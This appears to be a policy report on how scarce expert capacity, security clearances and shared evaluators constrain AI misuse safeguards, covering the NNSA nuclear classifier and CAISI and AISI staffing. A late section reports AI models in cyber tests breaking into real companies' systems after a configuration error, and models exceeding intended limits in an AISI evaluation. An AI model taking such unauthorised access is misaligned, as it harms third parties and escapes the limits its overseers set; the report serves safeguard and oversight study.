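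American employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs in the first nine months of 2026, according to data from the staffing firm CyberSN reported in *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026). That was the lowest total for the period in four years of records, 26.4 percent below 2025, an unusually strong year, and about 4 percent below 2024. Adverts for penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, fell by nearly half. Adverts for AI security engineers more than tripled, but only to about 2,400.

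Penetration testing is the category in these figures closest to testing a cyber safeguard. If employers want fewer penetration testers, AI developers may find it easier to recruit them, which counts against the second premise. But job adverts don't show how many skilled people are looking for work. Experienced testers may also be in demand even when average ones are not. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026), which reports on the same SANS survey, notes that experienced professionals remain the hardest to recruit and that senior posts take longest to fill.

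### Competition from AI-found vulnerabilities

AI has also created new demand for people who can judge software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in important software, and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reported 23,019 suspected flaws in the open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

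People have to reproduce each suspected flaw, reassess how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the software's maintainers, who then have to design a patch. By the time of the update, six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 serious findings, or fewer than three in ten. About 91 percent of those assessed turned out to be real.

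Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic said the bottleneck was human capacity to check, report and patch flaws, though it added that many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix.

The security company Tuskira calculated that the project found about 25 verified vulnerabilities a day and led to about 1.5 credited fixes a day, according to *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (Help Net Security, 2026). Some maintainers don't announce their fixes, so the true rate is probably higher. Outsiders also can't fully check Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the low number of patches weird and criticised the company for withholding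 details.

OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that it received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Over 12 months, only about one vulnerability report in ten led to a published vulnerability. The rest needed about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because proving a flaw harmless can be harder than proving it dangerous. If each report took one working day, nine a month would occupy less than half of one engineer's time, while 70 would occupy more than three engineers.

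Some of this work needs the same specialists as AI safeguards. A person who can reproduce a flaw and judge its severity can probably also judge whether a model's answer would give an attacker a working exploit. AI companies are paying for both kinds of work. *AI Finds the Holes*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that when OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began a project in June to find and fix flaws in open-source software, Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before it reached a maintainer. These engineers can't test classifiers during the hours they spend checking findings.

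The overlap is smaller for patching, because the best person to repair a program is usually someone who already knows its code, and most maintainers would not otherwise be testing AI safeguards. None of these accounts mentions a safeguard project that lost its testers to vulnerability work, so the claim that the two compete for people is an inference from the skills they require.

Cyber professionals outside these projects are also spending more time reviewing AI output. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 who use AI in their jobs and found that 63 percent had done so over the past year.

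Part of the new demand may not last, because much of it is waste. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system's core, complained of "enormous duplication" as different people used the same AI tools to find the same bugs. The code-hosting company GitHub now requires a working demonstration with each submission. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source reward programme from October 2026, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Such rules protect experts' time but may also turn away some real findings.

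Many real flaws can wait as well. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that the company VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. An organisation that knew which 14 to fix could leave most of the others for later. But identifying those 14 in advance takes some of the same expertise. Attackers are also getting faster, with the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack falling from 120 days to 80 in a year.

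### How quickly developers can add people

A new virologist takes years to train. In the United States, a doctorate in the biological sciences usually takes five or six years, and many scientists then spend several more in junior research posts before they lead their own research. Someone who began training in autumn 2026 would not have the eight years that OpenAI asks for until 2034, even if the company counted every year of study.

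Some tasks need less experience. A recent graduate could probably label many of the easier examples in a classifier's test data. Long training matters most for judgements that rest on laboratory practice, such as at which step beginners usually fail when growing a virus. Biologists often learn this from failed experiments that nobody publishes.

Teaching an experienced virologist to test AI models is much faster. Anthropic's biosecurity experts learned to do it within their six-month project in 2023. No developer has published the length of a standard training course, but weeks or a few months seems a reasonable estimate.

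Teaching a skilled red-teamer to judge as a virologist does takes far longer than teaching a virologist to red-team, because that judgement requires years of laboratory experience. A developer that needs people with both skills should therefore start with biologists. Retraining them increases the number of people who can test safeguards but not the number of biologists, and those biologists have less time for other work while they learn.

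Cybersecurity is easier to learn outside a formal institution, since anyone with a computer can practise on deliberately vulnerable software. Reaching the highest level still usually takes years, and AI may be reducing the jobs in which beginners have traditionally learned the profession. Among the organisations in the SANS survey whose cyber roles had changed, 32 percent had cut security analysts and 22 percent had cut incident responders. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 56 percent of participants thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, but 53 percent thought it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so the long-term effect is unclear.

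A company can reassign its general engineers within days. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Engineers like these already know the company's software and have access to its systems, so they can start almost at once to build monitoring tools, speed up a classifier, or fix weaknesses in the company's network.

Moving product engineers to a security team does not add domain experts. Those engineers still can't tell whether an answer about growing a virus contains the detail that a novice was missing. Even in cybersecurity, protecting a company's own systems is different from judging whether a new exploit would work against somebody else's. The move could still shorten lead times if engineering is the bottleneck. It could also slightly ease a shortage of experts by taking routine work off the company's cyber specialists.

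### Whether higher pay would end the shortage

An economist might object that the shortage should correct itself, because developers can raise their offers until enough biosecurity experts accept. Retired biodefence scientists may return to work, academics may take on consulting, and biologists at drug companies may change careers. Students will choose the field for its salaries. In its advert for a red-teaming specialist, OpenAI already accepts backgrounds in synthetic biology, microbiology and public health security, so it can recruit well beyond the people who have worked on weapons threats.

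This objection is persuasive over several years, but over a few months, higher pay mostly moves experts between employers. If a developer recruits a virologist from an organisation that tests models for several companies, it gains a full-time expert, and the other companies lose their share of the virologist's time. The total expert-hours available for safeguards stay the same, and the work may become less efficient if each company now repeats tests that the organisation could have run for all of them. Axios concluded in July that talent was flocking to the private sector instead of government, which fits this pattern.

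More money can bring experts into AI safeguard work before any new ones are trained, because most biologists work on other things. A virologist who leaves a vaccine company for an AI developer adds to safeguard work immediately, even though the world has no more virologists than before. Higher pay can also persuade a professor to consult for ten hours a week instead of five. The short-run effect of more money therefore depends on how many suitable people are doing other work and how much of their experience applies to judging a model's answers.

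Hiring also takes up some of the available time. A senior recruit may have to give notice, pass background checks and learn how the developer's safeguards work. If a developer has only about three months, as OpenAI had after its cyber forecast, and makes an offer on the first day, it might get a consultant within weeks, but a full-time expert might arrive only shortly before the release.

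## Security clearances and knowledge held by governments

A developer that hires a weapons expert may not learn everything the expert knows, because the law forbids the expert to share government secrets. The argument's third premise is that some of the knowledge needed for misuse safeguards is likewise available only to people with a security clearance. If so, fewer people can work on a safeguard than understand the threat, and offering higher salaries can't increase their number until a government has vetted the recruits. The premise fits nuclear weapons well, but it fits biology and cybersecurity only in part.

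### Classified, controlled and hazardous information

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. Only people with a clearance may see it, and giving it to anyone else can be a crime. The United States also has a category called controlled unclassified information, which can include a laboratory's security plans. Agencies must protect it, but people with a legitimate official reason can see it without a clearance. An information hazard is any knowledge that could cause harm if it spread, whatever its legal status, so a scientific journal article that anyone may lawfully read can be one.

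Most knowledge of how to design a nuclear weapon is classified. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson trace this to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, certain weapons information, known as Restricted Data, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger came from combining certain ideas for the first time.

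AI models also bring scattered ideas together, so Zhang and Henderson think a model's answers could be Restricted Data even if it was trained only on public text. They base this prediction on one case that does not bind other courts, but the possibility gives developers a strong reason not to investigate alone. A biologist at an AI company can ask a model how to grow a virus and read the answer, while an uncleared physicist who got a working nuclear bomb design from the same model might have put Restricted Data on an office computer.

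Biology has no equivalent law. Researchers publish work on dangerous pathogens because other scientists need it to make vaccines and track outbreaks, and governments mostly rely on persuasion to keep the riskiest details out of print. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods used to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its advice the following year, and both journals published revised papers with the methods included.

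Governments keep some biological secrets, such as intelligence about what particular states and terrorist groups are attempting, but secrecy is probably not the main obstacle for an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons as "scarce human expertise", the kind that only a few leading specialists have, and their skill may be rare even when the papers behind it are public.

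Cyber knowledge is also mostly open, except for software flaws that only their finder knows about. Anyone can take a course in breaking into networks or look up known flaws. Intelligence agencies classify the undisclosed flaws they intend to use, along with much of what they know about other countries' hackers. But a secret flaw loses most of its value once somebody else finds it and the software's maker fixes it, which AI models have made more likely. Testers can also find out whether a model can discover new flaws by giving it a simulated network to attack, so they don't need to know the ones an agency keeps secret.

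In biology and cybersecurity, classified knowledge matters most for the threat model. An intelligence analyst may know that a group has tried a certain route and failed at a certain step. A developer with that information would know where a model's help would matter most. Labelling training examples and grading answers depend much more on ordinary scientific or technical skill.

### How a clearance works

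People can't apply for a US security clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them for a particular job, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors. A virologist who hopes to advise AI companies therefore can't get cleared in advance, and an AI company that isn't an approved contractor can't sponsor a virologist.

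Investigators then check the applicant's background, and officials decide whether to trust the person with secrets, a stage called adjudication. To see specific classified information, a clearance holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires it. An engineer cleared to work on submarines, for example, has no right to see files on biological threats.

Cleared people must also use approved buildings and computers. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for Secret and Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Its staff can put classified questions to a company's model only after someone installs the model on a system like this. The same rules limit what a cleared employee can do for a developer. A secret briefing may convince her that a certain topic needs blocking,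 but she can't tell her uncleared colleagues why.

Most American clearances go through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the agency's latest average times for applicants from private industry:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the application | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
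| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

The government's targets are 75 days for a Top Secret clearance and 40 for a Secret one, according to USFCR. A Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, and OpenAI had about three months between its cyber forecast and the release. If a developer began an expert's Top Secret application on the day of such a forecast, the clearance would arrive, on average, about five months after the release.

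Other official figures show shorter times, mainly because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, a progress report from the body that oversees American vetting, gives 60 days for the most thorough investigations and 40 for the next level down. These figures leave out adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases. The previous edition, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, covers the whole process across government, again without the slowest tenth, and gives 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret.

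The times for industry may not have worsened as much as they seem. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 and 156 days a few months earlier, but only for the fastest 90 percent of cases, whereas the latest figures include all cases. The number of pending investigations did rise, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. The underlying records are also poor. A December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20 percent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on another recruitment site. The Energy Department, which includes NNSA, publishes its own processing times (ClearanceJobs, *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics*),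 so the wait for access to nuclear secrets may differ.

Britain publishes less information on vetting times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) says that the vetting service aims to complete 85 percent of its most thorough checks, called Developed Vetting, within 95 days. In April 2022 it completed only 7 percent in that time. In an answer to Parliament in April 2026, published as the Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026), the minister said the service was meeting its targets but declined to give detailed figures. Some employers add their own check. Britain's civil nuclear regulator took a further 12 days on average, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024).

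Governments can speed up some clearance applications. In Australia, the median wait for the highest clearance was 184 days in the year to November 2026, but 84 days for priority cases, according to AGSVA (2026), the country's vetting agency. British departments could ask for faster treatment for up to 3 percent of their requests. American agencies can let people begin work after early checks, and the Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of those being vetted start this way. Starting work doesn't automatically give them access to classified information.

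The quickest solution is to hire somebody who already has a clearance. Within the Pentagon, officials take up to two days to accept a vetted worker who moves to a new organisation. A developer with a three-month deadline would therefore look for cleared experts, most of whom already work for a government or one of its contractors.

### The nuclear classifier

Developers can avoid much of this delay if cleared experts turn what they know into something that uncleared engineers can use. In the best-documented case, Anthropic worked with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories to develop a classifier that detects conversations about building nuclear weapons.

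The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it would help someone develop a nuclear weapon. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that they worked in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

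After a year of this, the two organisations began building a safeguard. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA deliberately wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff receive it. Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a classifier.

They then had to check that the classifier worked, which was awkward because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the labels were correct. The engineers made corrections and repeated the process.

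In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, August 2025) reported that Anthropic was already using the classifier on a limited amount of traffic.

We can estimate the test's makeup from these percentages. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. If it was exactly 300, about 219 prompts were harmful and only about 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

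A perfect record on 81 harmless prompts is weak evidence about millions of real conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. It would also raise 20,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations.

The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but has not given a detection rate for that traffic,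 and all the performance figures come from the company.

### What the conversion lost

The method works because an expert can often identify dangerous questions without revealing the answers. For example, a bank can tell its receptionists to report anyone who asks when the vault guards change shifts, and the receptionists don't need to know the times. NNSA's list presumably works similarly, by describing what a weapon builder would ask about. Checking the labels is similarly safe because an expert who marks a prompt as harmful reveals very little about how to build a bomb.

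But NNSA couldn't put a material on a list for uncleared readers if asking about it would reveal that it matters in a weapon. The classifier may therefore be weakest on the most sensitive topics. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because neither the full list nor the red-teaming results are public.

Anthropic's engineers also received the indicators without all of the reasoning behind them. If a user asks about a process that differs in one respect from one on the list, an engineer would have to guess whether the difference matters or ask NNSA, while a weapons scientist would know. The engineers would also struggle to judge how serious the missed prompts were, since a classifier that misses 5 percent of harmful questions is much more worrying if those questions are the most useful to a weapon builder. NNSA's experts could tell them, so the method still takes some time from cleared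 experts whenever the classifier changes.

In exchange, others can reuse the result. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. If they do, NNSA won't have to spend a year with each one, and one group of cleared experts could support safeguards at many companies. That weakens the argument that expert time limits how many projects can run in parallel. It is unclear how many developers have taken up the offer.

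### Whether it had to take a year

The whole project took about 16 months, from April 2024 to August 2025. NNSA spent the first year testing what the models could do, in a pilot originally due to end in February 2025. Once the two sides decided to build a classifier, they wrote the indicators and trained, tested and deployed the classifier in roughly four months. Other safeguards built on classified knowledge may therefore not need the full 16 months, which would be a serious delay.

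Some of the earlier testing was probably necessary. NNSA's staff already understood nuclear weapons, but they had to learn how a model responds to different kinds of question, and Anthropic says the red-teaming informed the list. The first project also had to set up things that a second would reuse, including a way to run Claude in a top secret environment. A second project with another developer might be months shorter.

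Anthropic hasn't published how many NNSA staff took part or how many hours they worked. A year of work could mean thousands of expert-hours or a few afternoons a month. The company says the hardest part was getting a security agency and a private firm to work together, rather than any technical problem. If so, adding more nuclear scientists might not have made the classifier ready much sooner.

Such arrangements can also break down. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026), and the defence secretary designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude because it wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or in weapons that act without human involvement.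 An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

The dispute also affected other agencies that work on threats. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the dispute had cut off parts of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, from one of Anthropic's most capable models. The dispute was still in court in October, when Anthropic asked a full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the designation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

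It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Anthropic's models or advises on the classifier. The classifier could keep running without the agency, because it contains nothing that Anthropic needs a clearance to hold. But if the partnership has ended, Anthropic would have no obvious way to check new versions against classified knowledge, however many nuclear scientists it hired.

### Whether the method carries over

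NNSA was the natural partner for the nuclear project because it and its laboratories hold most of America's knowledge of nuclear weapons. No US agency has an equivalent role in biology. Health agencies, the military, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence services each hold some of the relevant knowledge, while universities and companies hold most of the science. A developer that wanted a similar list for biology might have to persuade several agencies to agree on one, and each could object to including its own secrets.

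In most of biology, though, uncleared scientists can work from the published literature, so SecureBio and the Frontier Model Forum can work on shared definitions without asking a government to declassify anything. Officials could still improve these definitions by saying which of the known routes deserves the most attention, without revealing how they know.

Legitimate and dangerous requests are also harder to tell apart in biology than in nuclear science. Someone asking about reactors or radiation treatment rarely needs the details that a bomb designer needs, but a vaccine researcher may need the same instructions as an attacker. A list of warning signs would flag many legitimate scientists, and experts would have to check far more borderline examples than the few hundred prompts NNSA reviewed.

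In cybersecurity, the main difficulty is that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A list of secret software flaws would lose much of its value as companies patched them, whereas a good indicator for nuclear weapons stays useful for years because the physics doesn't change. An agency that still wanted to use a flaw would also have good reason to leave it off the list. Agencies can share knowledge that lasts longer, such as how a hostile state's hackers choose targets and hide their tracks. They already pass much of this to network defenders in unclassified form, and an AI developer could use the same warnings to decide which accounts to investigate.

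The nuclear classifier is still the only well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a government turned classified threat knowledge into a safeguard at an AI company. CAISI, the American testing centre, announced agreements in May 2026 that support information-sharing and tests in classified settings, but the announcement describes no specific transfer of secrets (NIST, 2026). Salem also reported OpenAI's agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, which gives the military access to the models but does not necessarily give OpenAI knowledge of threats. Other transfers may have taken place in secret, since a government that briefed a developer on a terrorist group's biological plans would be unlikely to announce it.

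## Developers, contractors and governments sharing the same experts

An expert with the right knowledge, and a clearance if needed, may still be busy with another client. The argument's fourth premise is that developers and governments use the same people at the same time. They clearly use many of the same organisations. But those organisations rarely publish who worked on which test, so it is much harder to tell how often two projects need the same person in the same week.

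### Who tests for whom

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their own teams working on safety controls, but they also use outside testers, for reasons beyond a lack of staff. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that partners offer an independent view of its models and a wider range of test environments than it could build alone.

In biology, the best-documented shared evaluator is SecureBio, which advised Anthropic on its ASL-3 safeguards and tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. The two developers may also have hired some of the same biologists under different company names, because Anthropic consulted Deloitte and OpenAI used specialists at Gryphon Scientific, whose business Deloitte bought in 2024.

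In cybersecurity, four developers have used the same small company. Irregular, an Israeli start-up founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests AI models before release by having them attack simulated networks. It has worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, and Meta is also a client. Globes, citing CNBC, counts Irregular among a small number of organisations worldwide that can do advanced cyber testing of AI models, along with the non-profit METR and the company Apollo Research. This is a journalist's judgement, and it leaves out government institutes and the developers' own testers. The business database PitchBook puts Irregular's staff at about 35, and The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts it at roughly 45.

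The two government institutes also test for several companies.

| Evaluator | Main subjects | Developers whose models it has tested or agreed to test |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| AISI | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| CAISI | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |

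Anthropic and OpenAI have used all four. There is also good evidence that evaluators work for rival developers at about the same time. Irregular's environments were used for Claude models in April 2026 and for Google's Gemini in May. In July, AISI ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the same cyber evaluation.

Developers can share an evaluator without sharing the same people. SecureBio, for example, could send one virologist to OpenAI and another to Anthropic. But eight of its members assessed ChatGPT agent. If two developers wanted assessments of that size in the same week, SecureBio would need 16 suitable people, or one developer would have to wait or accept a smaller team.

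### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI has roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of human behaviour, and whether models can detect when they are being tested, so only some of the staff can be biologists.

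People who aren't biologists do some of AISI's work on biological weapons. When a reporter visited, the four people trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax were AI experts, and their team leader is a computer scientist. AISI's most sought-after staff may be people who are good at attacking models, and developers want them too.

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. OpenAI advertised a job for a biosafety red-teaming specialist at up to $320,000, over 60 percent more, plus shares. Many AISI staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies, some worth millions of dollars, to do what some of them call a "tour of duty" in government. So lower pay hasn't stopped AISI from attracting skilled people, but it may affect how long they stay. Those who leave will probably find the best-paid offers at the companies whose models they used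 to test.

Other parts of government also want these experts' time. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. These institutes will eventually train new evaluators, but in their first years they need experienced ones, whom few organisations employ.

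### The American centre and the agencies behind it

CAISI is smaller than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It reported that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, so if AISI has 100 employees, CAISI has about 30.

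Other reports put CAISI's funding at only $10 million because they leave out the loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described $10 million as about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, which roughly agrees with the just under $90 million implied by the earlier comparison.

Congress has given CAISI the same $10 million for three years in a row, while its work has grown. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI now works with five developers, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

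Forty evaluations is a lot for about 30 people, but the number of expert-hours can't be worked out from that count. NIST did not say how long a typical evaluation lasts or how many covered biology. Many of the evaluations measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards work. Developers frequently give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed for that purpose.

CAISI can borrow experts from the rest of the government. It convenes a taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from several agencies, and evaluators from across government may join its tests. Because its agreements allow classified testing, CAISI can also use cleared specialists without hiring them. It can therefore do more than its own staff could alone. But a weapons scientist who joins a test for two weeks leaves other government work undone, and her agency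 may refuse to lend her when it is busy.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI should expand the TRAINS taskforce's work to include testing biological design tools, which are AI models that design proteins or genomes. Evaluating these tools also requires biologists. CSIS also warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI's expertise.

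In June 2026 an executive order gave part of the cyber work to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The NSA has many cyber specialists, so the order may bring new people into AI testing. But the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers, so the agency could find a weakness that the developer never hears about.

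### Turnover and money at CAISI

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reported that the head of NIST took over as acting director. In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head, and other staff had left.

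Burns's removal points to another way sharing can reduce the supply of experts. Much of the experience with the most capable models is inside the companies that build them. A government that refuses to hire from those companies, or from one it is in a dispute with, rules out some of the best-qualified candidates. Britain has handled the conflict of interest differently. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining.

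In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If other evaluators can't see what CAISI has tested, they may spend expert time repeating its work. Transformer observed that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, however, Anthropic had earlier thanked both institutes for work that had "materially improved" its security.

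Several members of Congress want to give CAISI more money. A bill that would make it permanent provides $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that he proposed the larger sum and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources said he withdrew it because of a House spending ceiling of $20 million.

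Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the same hearing that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. This is the most direct official statement that government and industry compete for the same people, but Kratsios was talking about hiring and did not mention any delayed tests.

### One contractor's error at four developers

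Sharing an evaluator has a second cost, which has nothing to do with waiting. A mistake by one contractor can affect all its clients.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three happened during tests involving Irregular's environments. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and accepted that both could have checked more carefully.

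Other Irregular clients had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it about an incident on 29 July, and Meta confirmed one in early August. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes its clients' disclosures to one underlying issue. The company declined to answer when Martin (2026) asked whether any other clients were affected, as reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

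Two other incidents that summer did not involve Irregular. In one, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI ran itself. In the other, AISI gave models internet access for a cyber evaluation, and some of them acted outside the limits it intended. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. Like Irregular, AISI was testing models from more than one developer, so both developers had to deal with the consequences.

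Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July because of the errors. It soon restarted the internal ones. The external tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by 31 August, so that pause lasted at most 39 days. Irregular also paused the affected evaluations, and OpenAI began reviewing how it works with outside testers. Anthropic did not say whether the pause delayed any model or safeguard.

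Testing also became more laborious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices. Before a test, the evaluator should have the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close human supervision. During the test, automated monitors should run continuously and alert a person if the model goes out of bounds. Irregular is expanding its manual review of what models do and has set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. The company has about 45 people, so some of those doing this work would probably otherwise be building or running tests.

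Manual review alone can't catch much. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so an expert who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing an incident. Automated monitoring is also difficult, because a model behaving properly in a hacking test looks just like an attacker, so someone who understands both the test and the attack has to set up the monitors.

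If the four developers had each used a different contractor, Irregular's mistake would have affected only one of them. But more contractors would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, since OpenAI and AISI had incidents of their own. Sharing a contractor also made the repair quicker, because Irregular could fix the fault once for everybody. It informed all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

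### Audits and embedded evaluators

New rules and company promises will increase demand for outside evaluators. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California is planning a registry of auditors. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

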